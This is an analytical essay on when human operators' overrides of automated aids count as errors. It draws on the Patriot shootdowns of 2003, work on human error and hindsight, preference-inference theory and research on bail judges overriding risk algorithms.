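The Patriot air defence system shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) counts both among Patriot's 11 "ballistic missile engagements" of the war, although the system had classified the Tornado as a different kind of missile. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot on and off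 since the late 1970s and led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns.

The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre described the crews' job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Such work seems likely to make people complacent, and Hawley says that the crews' over-reliance contributed to the shootings. But much of his account concerns how little the crews were able to check.

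Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is more likely to mistake one object for another. Once an automatic engagement began, operators had few chances to influence it. The Army originally advised against using this mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot faced Iraqi Scud missiles too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. Afterwards the Army gave crews less training, staffed them with less experienced people, and expected them to trust the system without question. Its own board of inquiry later criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking.

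In the first shooting, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Afterwards, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had units put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode.

The second shooting happened under this new precaution. Radar interference created a false missile track, and the tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers readied, without intending to fire. Because the units below were in automatic mode, readying a launcher amounted to ordering it to fire. The interceptor was launched at a missile that didn't exist and hit the F-18. The precaution could work only if the director knew which mode the units were in and kept it in mind, and Hawley thinks the director either didn't know or forgot under pressure.

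The board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the director, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews in both shootings did what the Army had trained them to do.

With lives at stake, the effort of checking can hardly have been the deciding factor. Time mattered far more, because a crew that pauses to check may let a real missile through. If Hawley's count is typical, every 11 engagements include two mistakes and nine real missiles. Suppose a pause lets through one real missile in 20, and that this is as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. Pausing then leads to an average of 0.45 missile strikes per 11 engagements. A crew that can recognise a tenth of the mistakes prevents only 0.2 shootings and would do better to let the machine fire. A crew that can recognise six-tenths prevents 1.2 and should check. Apart from Hawley's count,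 these figures are invented, but they show how the Army's choices about training and displays could determine whether checking was worthwhile.

Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He is also unsure whether any amount of training would be enough, because people are so bad at staying alert for rare events and stepping in at short notice.

Hawley warned the Army about automatic mode well before the shootings, although being ignored gave him reason to see them as inevitable. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) updates a paper he drafted in 1992, which argued that operators who become supervisors of a machine lose track of the situation and lose their skills. Hawley claims only that his field can predict the kinds of error that will occur, and admits that it is very weak at predicting when or how many.

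The Army has since accepted that Patriot can be wrong. It added oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and began teaching operators how to question the system's classifications. These changes should help crews catch mistakes. But Hawley wrote that, as of 2017, training was not much longer than before and crews still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. Similar incidents kept occurring in operational tests, especially when a test departed from its script and operators faced situations they hadn't trained for.

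## How the assumed objective decides the label

The board of inquiry into the Patriot shootings recommended reprimanding the tactical director, whereas Hawley thought the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. They hardly disagreed about the facts, but the board compared the director's conduct with what would have saved the F-18, while Hawley compared it with the training. In disputes over misuse and disuse, the two sides also often judge much the same facts by different standards, but there they usually differ over what the operator should have been trying to achieve.

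### The argument

The case for judging operators by more than task success has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A choice is an error only relative to an objective. It is an error if another available option would have served that objective better, judged by what the chooser could have known at the time.
2. People who study or supervise operators usually assume that the objective is success at the task.
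3. Operators may have other objectives, such as a good reputation, safety from blame or less effort.
4. The option that best serves one of these other objectives can be the worse option for the task.
5. Therefore the same act can be disuse, or misuse, by the employer's standard and a sound choice for the operator.

Outside work, few people would dispute that whether a choice is an error depends on the person's objective. Taking the coast road home is a mistake for a driver in a hurry, but not for one who wants to see the sea. The claim that operators have other objectives needs evidence. Some comes from Almog's study, in which freelancers accepted an AI's advice less often when an evaluator could see them do it.

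The conclusion says only that such cases are possible. It doesn't say how common they are, or that employers should put up with them.

### One override, four objectives

In the earlier example, the operator is right 80% of the time and the aid 90%. Here the aid reports no target, but the operator thinks there is one and reports it, with a 31% chance of being right (8 in 26). The table shows how this override scores under four objectives. For each objective, the last column gives the chance of being right above which the operator should override.

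| Objective | Overriding | Following | Override above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.31 correct | 0.69 correct | 50% |
| Least harm, if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm | 0.69 harm | 3.08 harm | 9% |
| Credit, if a superior gives three units for correctly contradicting the aid and one for correctly agreeing | 0.92 credit | 0.69 credit | 25% |
| Earning by one's own work, if a reward won with the aid's answer is worth a quarter as much | 0.31 reward | 0.17 reward | 20% |

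The operator, the aid and the evidence are the same in all four cases, but the override is an error under the first objective and the better choice under the other three.

The last row describes students like those in the coupon experiment who, as Dzindolet and colleagues reported, thought their earnings should depend on their own performance. In a disagreement like this one, such a student should override if a coupon won with the aid's answer is worth less than 8/18, or 44%, of one won unaided. This is the reciprocal of the credit-seeking operator's threshold of 2.25. The arithmetic is the same whether the extra value comes from a manager's opinion or the student's own conscience, but hiding the aid's answers from the manager would remove only the first reason to override.

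A much weaker preference for winning with their own answers is enough to justify refusing the aid when students have to choose either their own answers or the aid's for all trials, as in the coupon experiment. A student who is right 80% of the time should then refuse an aid that is right 90% of the time if winnings from the aid's answers are worth less than 89% as much to the student as winnings from their own.

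If the employer also considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, the override serves the assigned objective and is not disuse. But if the employer wants accuracy and the operator overrides the automation to get credit or to earn their own reward, the override is still disuse, however sensible it is for the operator.

A different objective doesn't justify every override, either. When only the aid reports a target, the figures for credit and for earning one's own reward stay the same, but an operator who wants to minimise harm should follow the aid.

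### Whose objective the act fails

An act can fail the employer's objective, the operator's, both or neither. In these examples the employer wants accurate or useful work.

| | Serves the operator's own objective | Fails the operator's own objective |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the assigned objective | A freelancer who wants a high score, and is unsure of an image, accepts the answer of a more accurate AI | An operator who wants to avoid blame overrides a less accurate aid, unaware that superiors punish wrong overrides three times as heavily as wrong agreement |
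| Fails the assigned objective | An engineer gives AI agents pointless tasks to satisfy a manager who watches usage figures | A worker overrides a more accurate aid to impress an evaluator who sees only final accuracy |

The worker who tries to impress the evaluator wrongly expects extra credit for contradicting the aid. This evaluator never sees the aid's answers, so every correct answer earns the same credit. In the 80/90 example, overriding earns 0.31 units of credit on average and following earns 0.69. The worker knows the aid is more likely to be right, so the override fits Cornelius's definition of an intent error. Judged by the worker's own objective, however, it is an appraisal error, because the worker misjudges what the evaluator rewards. A sentence explaining what the evaluator sees might correct it.

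Overriding can fail even when the worker's mistake is smaller. Suppose the worker expects triple credit for correctly contradicting the aid, but the superior gives only double. Over 26 disagreements, always overriding earns 16 units and always following the aid earns 18.

Employers have little reason to notice when an operator's choice serves the organisation and harms only the operator. Nobody is likely to file an incident report about an operator who overrides a less accurate aid and takes more blame than if he had followed it. Workplace records of "errors" will therefore mostly contain acts that harmed the employer, whether or not they also harmed the operator.

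### Local rationality

Safety researchers reached a similar position by studying accidents. Woods and Cook begin *Perspectives on Human Error* with the astronomer Maskelyne, who fired his assistant Kinnebrook in 1796 because their observations did not match. Another astronomer, Bessel, later found that observers differed widely when using the methods of the day, which required them to combine the sound of a clock with the view through a telescope. Maskelyne had treated his own readings as the standard, and he would have been the one in error if Kinnebrook's had been the standard instead.

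Woods and Cook start from the computer scientist Allen Newell's principle that people use their knowledge to pursue their goals. People have limited knowledge and attention, and their goals may conflict. An act is "locally rational" if it makes sense given what the person knew, was attending to and was trying to achieve, even if it breaks a rule or turns out badly.

This view owes much to the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who held that calling something an error means comparing it with a standard. The standard is fairly clear in repetitive work with a fixed procedure, but less clear when a doctor must decide whether an AI's advice fits an unusual patient, because several ways to proceed may be acceptable. Woods and Cook add that anyone looking back at a system can find any number of errors by changing the standard.

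Their example of conflicting goals is an anaesthetist preparing a patient for surgery. Anaesthetists most often acknowledge the goal of keeping the patient safe, but they also try to control costs, avoid lawsuits, stay on good terms with surgeons and keep resources free for emergencies. Suppose the anaesthetist finds a slight hint of a problem. Another test might reveal something important, but it would delay the operation and could carry risks. A reviewer can call it an error if the anaesthetist skips the test and the patient comes to harm, but if the anaesthetist routinely orders such tests and they find nothing, a manager can complain about the delays.

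More decisions can be excused under local rationality than under the argument about objectives, because local rationality also takes the operator's beliefs as given. Suppose an operator overrides an aid that is right 90% of the time because he sincerely believes that he is right 92% of the time. The override is locally rational. But if he has seen a long record showing that he is right only 80% of the time, he could have known better, and he has made an appraisal error even by his own objective. An investigator who finds that an act made sense to the operator has explained it, but still has to ask whether the operator had good reason for the belief behind it.

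### How hindsight selects the objective

People who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by the result. In a 1991 experiment that Woods and Cook describe, Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked anaesthesiologists to rate the care in a set of cases. The anaesthesiologists consistently rated care as substandard when the outcome was bad and rated identical care as acceptable when the outcome was neutral. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know the outcome of an event also overestimate how predictable it was, even when warned to guard against this.

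In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) distinguish bad outcomes from flawed problem-solving, which they define as a departure from some standard of how to solve problems. A good process can end badly, as when an operator sensibly overrides the aid to avoid a serious miss and turns out to be wrong.

Hindsight also affects which objective a reviewer assumes. According to Woods and Cook, reviewers know which goal turned out to be critical and assume that it should have been obvious beforehand. The radiologist's job seems to have been finding cancers if one was missed, or sparing patients needless procedures if a healthy patient had a biopsy. But the radiologist had to weigh both aims before anyone knew whether the patient had cancer.

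An airline crash at Dryden, Ontario, shows how much a reviewer can miss, although automation had no part in the captain's dilemma. The flight could carry all the waiting passengers or enough fuel to reach its destination, but not both. The captain chose to leave passengers behind. The airline overruled him and removed fuel instead, so the aircraft had to stop at Dryden to refuel, and freezing rain began there. Safety rules forbade de-icing with an engine running. The crew could not shut the engines down because they had no way to restart them: the auxiliary power unit was broken and the airport had no starting equipment. The captain took off with ice on the wings, and the aircraft crashed.

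The captain took off despite the ice, and the immediate reaction was to blame pilot error because he seemed to have recklessly ignored an obvious danger. The official inquiry reconstructed the situation he faced. Staying on the ground would have stranded a full plane, disrupted the schedule and cost the airline money, and he might have faced sanctions. These pressures explain why he was tempted to leave, but they don't make the take-off a sound decision. The lives on board mattered so much more than the schedule that leaving was reasonable only if the ice seemed almost harmless from the cockpit.

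Woods and colleagues describe the attribution of error as a social and psychological process rather than an objective, technical one. This is a good description of how people choose a standard, but not of the whole judgement. Once two observers agree on the objective and on what the operator could have known, they can work out which option was better. For example, both would calculate that the 80% operator's override has a 31% chance of being right.

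### If any goal will do

One objection to the argument about objectives is that no act would ever count as an error, because an observer who can assume any goal can make any act look sensible. If an operator overrides a perfect machine, for example, the observer can say that the operator wanted to override it.

In *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*, Dekker calls human error a judgement people make in hindsight about work that made sense to the workers at the time. This is often true, but it doesn't follow that human error does not exist, because work can make sense to the person doing it and still be a poor way to get what that person wants.

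A goal explains an act only if it would have ruled out some other acts. Suppose an operator gets one unit of credit for correctly agreeing with the aid and three for correctly contradicting it. The operator should then override when the chance that the override is right is above 25%. Overriding at a 10% chance gives an expected credit of 0.3 units, compared with 0.9 for agreeing, so it is an error by the operator's own objective. "Wanting to override" is consistent with every override, so it explains none of them. An observer also needs evidence of the goal besides the act it is supposed to explain, because otherwise the goal is only a guess that fits the act.

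Even if an observer proves that an operator wanted credit and chose the best way to get it, the employer can still call the override an error because it made a correct answer less likely. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a 2021 review, concludes that the field should shift its focus from individual error to the failure of systems. That is a sensible way to look for the causes of accidents, but a hospital still has to decide when its doctors should follow an AI, which requires judging some choices to be better than others.

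### The objective that comes with the job

Another objection is that operators accept the assigned objective when they take the job. A radiologist, for example, agrees to look after patients, so a private goal such as looking clever may explain an override but doesn't excuse it.

This is largely right about responsibility. An inspector who takes a bribe may be acting rationally, but that doesn't make it acceptable. The argument about objectives shows at most that an operator chose well for themselves. Whether they were entitled to make that choice depends on what they had agreed to and who would bear the loss.

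But employers don't always make the agreement clear. Woods and Cook point out that the goals staff infer from an organisation's behaviour may be quite different from those its managers acknowledge. Their example is two US Navy ships, the *Stark*, which was hit by Iraqi missiles in 1987 and had not fired back, and the *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew took it for an attacker. The Navy removed the captain of the *Stark* from command but not the captain of the *Vincennes*. Woods and Cook think this difference sent other commanders an implicit but very clear message. A commander could reasonably conclude that the Navy considered failing to fire worse than firing by mistake, regardless of its written rules. An officer who then fired on weak evidence would be following the objective that the Navy had enforced.

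Employees also agree to give up only so much for their employer. Suppose following the aid in one disagreement would save the firm $20 on average, but would raise the operator's chance of losing a $40,000 job by one percentage point because managers might decide that the aid could work alone. Following the aid then costs the operator $400 on average. Operators who override the aid are putting their own interests first, but few people would say that taking the job meant agreeing to lose $400 to save the firm $20. But if the override put a patient's life at risk, the patient's interest would come first.

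### Being wrong about one's own goals

People can also be wrong about what serves their own goals, like the worker who overrides the automation to impress an evaluator who sees only accuracy. So operators can't prove a choice was sound just by saying it was what they wanted to do. This is consistent with the argument about objectives, in which each operator's objective is another standard that the operator may fail to meet.

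An observer who assumes that operators care only about reputation can misjudge their choices, just as one who assumes they care only about accuracy can. Most operators who want credit also care to some extent about getting the answer right. Suppose an operator gets triple credit for correctly contradicting the aid, and also values each correct answer for its own sake at *w* units of credit. Over 26 disagreements, always overriding is worth 24 + 8*w* and always following is worth 18 + 18*w*, so overriding is better only if *w* is less than 0.6. If *w* is 1, an observer who considers only reputation will call overriding sound, although the operator would have been better off following the aid.

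### What an experiment has to tell its participants

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by telling participants exactly what to aim for. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that an experiment can show flawed decisions only if it gives participants enough information to identify the best one. They consider the information sufficient if a perfectly rational person could use it to work out what to do. That person would need to know the available actions, the possible states of the world, how the information relates to those states and how the researchers will score each result.

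Suppose participants see a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. Researchers should judge each decision by whether it was the best choice given the forecast and the scoring rule, not by whether it rained. They should also tell participants the scoring rule before they decide.

Another of their examples, about booking flights, shows how much the payment rule can matter. Under one rule, a participant gains 50 cents for booking a flight that leaves on time and loses $1 for booking one that is delayed. Declining a flight loses 50 cents if it would have been on time and gains 80 cents if it would have been delayed. The participant should book only if the chance of a delay is below about 36%. Under a simpler rule that takes away 50 cents for booking a delayed flight or declining an on-time one, the cutoff is 50%. Someone who thinks a delay is 40% likely should decline under the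 first rule and book under the second. Researchers who don't tell participants which rule applies can't call either choice a mistake.

Participants can know the rule and still lack the information they need to apply it well. In a fuller version of the example, they know the simpler rule and that the AI's predictions are 80% accurate, but not how often flights are delayed. They also see the AI's confidence for each flight, but it isn't adjusted for whether the AI has predicted a delay. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time when it predicts an on-time flight and only 40% of the time when it predicts a delay, which can still average 80% overall. Participants who declined every flight with a predicted delay would be wrong about 60% of those flights. Researchers might call this over-reliance, but the participants had no way of knowing that these predictions were so poor.

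Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. For another 4, the published description wasn't detailed enough to tell. Two researchers divided up the experiments to classify them and discussed the difficult ones, so a different pair might have counted a few differently, but probably not enough to change the overall result.

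Many of the experiments also paid participants by one standard and judged them by another. Only 7 of the 39 used the same scoring rule for both, and 14 paid a flat fee. Suppose the fee is $5 for a task that takes 30 minutes with careful checking and 10 minutes without. A participant who accepts every AI recommendation without checking earns the equivalent of $30 an hour instead of $10. Researchers who score accuracy may record over-reliance, even though the participant chose the better-paid way to do the task.

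These experiments can still measure whether an AI improves accuracy, if researchers randomly assign which participants get it. Hullman and colleagues object only to the further claim that participants decided badly when judged by a standard they had no chance to apply.

Telling participants the standard doesn't guarantee that they will adopt it. The calculation of the best decision assumes that they want the highest expected score, but Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that people outside the laboratory may do something for its intrinsic value, such as voting to feel like a good citizen. Some students in the coupon experiment had all the relevant figures and still wanted to earn the reward themselves.

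## Telling a mistake from a different goal

Experimenters can tell participants what to aim for, but an observer in a workplace usually sees only what operators chose and the outcome, and must infer their goals and beliefs. Some of the most careful attempts to infer them concern judges who set bail. These judges make thousands of similar decisions, the law gives them a fairly narrow objective, and in many places they can override an algorithm.

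### Same decisions, different reasons

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether and on what terms the defendant can go home until the trial. Releasing is a mistake if the defendant then fails to appear in court or commits a crime, and detaining is a mistake if the defendant would have done neither. Suppose a judge releases everyone whose chance of misconduct is below 20% and detains everyone else.

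A judge who detains defendants once their risk reaches 20% could be strict or mistaken, and the decisions would be the same either way. A strict judge estimates the risk correctly but considers a bad release four times as harmful as a needless detention. At a risk of 20%, the expected harm is then 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 from releasing and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from detaining, so 20% is the right threshold. A mistaken judge considers the two outcomes equally harmful, which would put the threshold at 50%, but overestimates risk so badly that 20% looks like 50%.

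More generally, let *r* be how many times as harmful the judge considers a bad release as a needless detention, and let *k* be the factor by which the judge overestimates the odds of misconduct. The judge releases a defendant when

*k* × *r* × true odds of misconduct < 1.

A 20% risk means odds of 1 to 4, so an observer who knows that a judge's threshold for detention is 20% can infer that *k* × *r* is 4. The judge could estimate the odds accurately and consider a bad release four times as bad as a needless detention (*k* = 1, *r* = 4), overestimate the odds fourfold and weigh the two errors equally (*k* = 4, *r* = 1), or fall somewhere in between. The judge could even underestimate the odds by half and consider a bad release eight times as bad as a needless detention. Watching more decisions would give a more precise estimate of the product, but it wouldn't separate *k* from *r*.

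Judges may also know things that the observer doesn't. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, gives expressions of remorse and gang tattoos as examples of things a judge can see and an algorithm can't. It adds that fatigue or a defendant's demeanour can sway a judge despite being weak evidence of risk, and that judges may care about deterrence or retribution as well as risk. A judge who jails someone with a clean record may therefore have been influenced by important information or by fatigue.

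Predicting a judge's decisions doesn't show whether the judge made a mistake or had a different goal. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes 2001 research by Dhami and Ayton, which found that simple decision trees with only a few cues could accurately model UK bail decisions. If one cue were a previous conviction, the tree would predict decisions equally well whether the court saw the conviction as a sign of risk or thought that people with convictions deserved less sympathy. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the same gap in recommendation software, which predicts what people will click on although its designers hope to learn what people prefer.

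### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores how much the person values each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns those values into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. They assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

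Even this observer can't rule out a single reward function, because for any values the person might have, some planner would turn them into the observed behaviour. This is easy to prove, since a planner could ignore the values and produce that behaviour regardless.

The natural reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. For the bail judge, they would be:

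- The judge wants nothing, and makes these decisions mechanically.
- The judge wants to make exactly these decisions, and succeeds every time.
- The judge wants to avoid making exactly these decisions, and fails every time.

Each explanation needs little more than a description of the judge's behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter, since it has to contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour. A sensible explanation would probably be longer. One might be that the judge wants to prevent both misconduct and needless detention but overestimates the risk from certain defendants, and it would have to specify how large each bias is and when it applies. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple, in which the judge wants the reverse but plans as if trying to prevent it.

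The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is less certain than the proof about reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture, supported by arguments such as people's long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. Their results about simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was very short. In practice, neither point does much to help an observer decide whether a judge is strict or mistaken.

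Observers therefore need to assume something about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observers can't derive them from behaviour alone. People make such assumptions constantly, and they must share many of them, because they often agree about who is being irrational.

An observer of bail decisions might assume that a missed court date matters equally to the judge no matter which defendant misses it. A judge who released a defendant with a 40% risk of missing court and detained one with a 10% risk would then have misjudged at least one of them, unless the judge had information the observer lacked. The observer could instead ask the judge, but would then have to assume that the judge knows his or her own motives and reports them honestly.

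### Payoffs the algorithm leaves out

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York City judges with an algorithm trained to predict what defendants would do if released. In one simulation, the algorithm's choices reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

The judges may be worse at predicting misconduct, but they may also have cared about something the algorithm didn't predict, which is the problem of omitted payoffs. Suppose the people a judge releases commit 20 thefts and 2 assaults, while those an algorithm would release commit 14 thefts and 4 assaults. The algorithm reduces the number of crimes from 22 to 18. But if an assault is as bad as ten thefts, it increases the harm from the equivalent of 40 thefts to 54, and the judge made the better choices.

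Kleinberg and colleagues checked the goals that seemed most likely to matter to judges but were left out of the algorithm's objective. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities. Concern about violence or racial equity therefore doesn't explain why the judges did worse. A preference for leniency doesn't explain it either, because the algorithm couldn't gain by jailing more people in a simulation that held the jailing rate fixed.

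These checks only cover payoffs that researchers think of and can measure. A judge's payoff could also plausibly depend on the defendant's age. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges who received risk scores when sentencing. The judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggested other objectives. According to an earlier version of the paper, they were systematically lenient to young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. The scores brought no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in incarceration.

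Many people think that youth makes an offender less blameworthy as well as more likely to reoffend. Blame is a legitimate consideration in sentencing, so a judge who is lenient toward a young offender may not have misjudged the risk, even though an observer who counted only new offences would call the leniency a prediction mistake. The same leniency is harder to defend in a bail decision if the law tells the judge to consider only risk.

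### A test for mistaken predictions

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) tests whether any goal within a broad class could justify a judge's decisions, rather than checking one payoff at a time. The test allows the judge to have any private information and to weigh the two kinds of mistake in any proportion, but it requires the judge's beliefs to be accurate on average, given the facts in the defendant's record.

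The researcher also has to assume which characteristics may directly affect how harmful the judge considers each mistake. For example, the judge might be harsher to defendants of one race or gentler to young ones, while previous missed court dates affect only the judge's estimate of risk. The researcher must also be able to put a limit on how many of the detained defendants would have failed to appear.

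The test needs both assumptions to identify any mistakes. If every characteristic can affect the judge's goals, the judge may have a different standard for each kind of defendant. And if the detained defendants could have had any failure rate, the judge may have known that all of them would abscond.

Under both assumptions, the judge must apply one cutoff to all defendants who share the characteristics that affect the judge's goals, releasing those who seem less risky than the cutoff and detaining the rest. If the judge's beliefs are accurate on average, no released group should fail to appear in court more often than a detained group would have if released.

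New York assigns cases to judges roughly at random within each courtroom and shift, so the defendants whom lenient judges release provide evidence about those whom strict judges detain. Suppose a strict judge sees 100 young defendants of one race with short criminal records and releases 60, of whom 6 fail to appear. Lenient colleagues release 90 out of every 100 similar defendants, and 12 of those 90 fail to appear. Releasing all 100 would lead to at most 22 failures to appear, even if the other 10 all missed court. Six of those 22 are among the strict judge's releases, so at most 16 of the 40 people that judge detained, or 40%, would have failed to appear.

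Suppose the same judge also releases some young defendants of the same race who have long records, and 45% of them fail to appear. The judge has released a riskier group while detaining a safer one. Neither the choice of cutoff nor private information explains this. The judge could have jailed the same number of people and had fewer missed court dates.

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, each of whom heard at least 5,000. A machine-learning model, trained on defendants whom other judges had released, sorted each judge's defendants into ten levels of risk. The table shows the share of the 25 judges who failed the test, after a correction for the number of judges tested.

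| Characteristics allowed to affect the judge's goals | Judges making systematic mistakes |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

At least five of these 25 judges therefore made systematic mistakes under every set of assumptions. In principle, allowing more characteristics to affect a judge's goals can only excuse more decisions. In practice, the share of judges found to make mistakes can still rise, because the test compares different groups of defendants each time, which changes how easily it detects a mistake.

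Many more judges may have made mistakes than the test detects. It looks for defendants whom a judge has ranked in the wrong order, so it would miss a judge who overestimated everyone's odds of misconduct by the same factor. That judge would rank defendants correctly and seem strict. A judge could also fail the test without mispredicting anything, if the researcher's assumption about goals is wrong. None of the four versions of the test allows a defendant's sex to affect the judge's goals, so a judge who preferred not to jail women could fail all of them.

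Rambachan points out that researchers can base the allowed characteristics on what the law permits. New York asks judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear. If researchers adopt that standard, a judge who fails the test has departed from the assigned objective, perhaps deliberately.

The pattern of the failures suggests that mistaken predictions were a large part of the problem. Judges who failed treated the defendants with the lowest and highest predicted risk as more alike than they were.

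### Judges who override an algorithm

Many bail judges now see an algorithm's recommendation before they decide. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first in the US to introduce such a system. The judges often overrode its recommendations, both to release and to detain.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants as the algorithm did but was more lenient would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm. Any difference should therefore reflect how well the judge could tell which defendants were risky.

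By this standard, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper to those their colleagues chose, so their advantage seems to have come from information outside the algorithm's data. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The more accurate judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

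Comparing judges at the same release rate removes differences in leniency but not every difference in goals. A judge who deliberately released risky young defendants and jailed safer older ones would still look unskilled. To check for this, Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis within groups of similar age, race, education and charge severity. They found similar results, both in this check and when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes.

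Some of the judges' behaviour could reflect either a mistake or a different goal. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the less accurate judges detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct. Angelova and colleagues call this an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. Fear of blame could also explain it, since such a case reminds a judge how badly a release can end. The effect was strongest for defendants who resembled people arrested for violent crimes. This fits a mistaken prediction slightly better, although a judge who feared blame might worry about the same defendants.

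Weitzner suggests that some of the overrides in this city may have been meant to protect a reputation. Elections provide some evidence of how judges respond to being watched. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

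A judge's skill at predicting misconduct is unlikely to vary with the electoral calendar, so these changes probably reflect incentives. But scrutiny made the judges agree with the algorithm more, whereas a desire to look skilled should make operators agree with it less. Voters may never notice a skilful override, but they will notice if someone the algorithm labelled high-risk is released and commits a crime.

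### Changing one thing at a time

An experimenter can distinguish between explanations that look the same in court records. Suppose three operators are each right 80% of the time and always override an aid that is right 90% of the time. The first thinks she is right 92% of the time, the second wants credit for contradicting the aid, and the third wants the answer to be his own work. The table shows how each should respond to three changes if they believe what the experimenter tells them.

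| Reason for overriding | Show both accuracy records | Pay for correct answers | Hide the aid's answers from the superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates her own accuracy | Follows the aid | Still overrides | Still overrides |
| Wants credit for contradicting the aid | Still overrides | Follows if the pay is high enough | Follows the aid |
| Wants the answer to be his own | Still overrides | Follows if the pay is high enough | Still overrides |

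We can tell the three operators apart by how they respond to all the changes, but not by how they respond to any one. Researchers have tried each change, but rarely more than one on the same people. Feedback persuaded some participants in Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce's experiment to accept a better machine. A possible bonus made no significant difference to the radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied. Almog's freelancers used AI more when their use was hidden from the evaluator.

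Visibility can discourage people from using technology for several reasons. In a companion experiment with participants from an online research panel, Almog ensured that their pay didn't depend on anyone's opinion of them. They still used the AI less when others could see them using it, which reduced their chance of a bonus. Career worries therefore can't be the whole explanation, and some people may just find it embarrassing to rely on a machine. Almog also cites Houeix's finding that taxi businesses in Senegal were slower to adopt digital payments when the payments created data that others could see. The reason there was contract enforcement, not concern about looking unskilled.

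Outside experiments, several things tend to change together. An election, for example, changes both how closely people watch a judge and what the judge could lose. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines a cleaner case in Kentucky, where bail judges could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants, but it did not change how the algorithm calculated risk.

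Lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50%, although the recommendation should have had no effect if judges used the algorithm only to learn about risk. The new policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, so some of the increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases, and calculated that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants just below the high-risk cutoff. The rate of lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, who were so obviously low-risk that judges could hardly have learned anything new from the algorithm.

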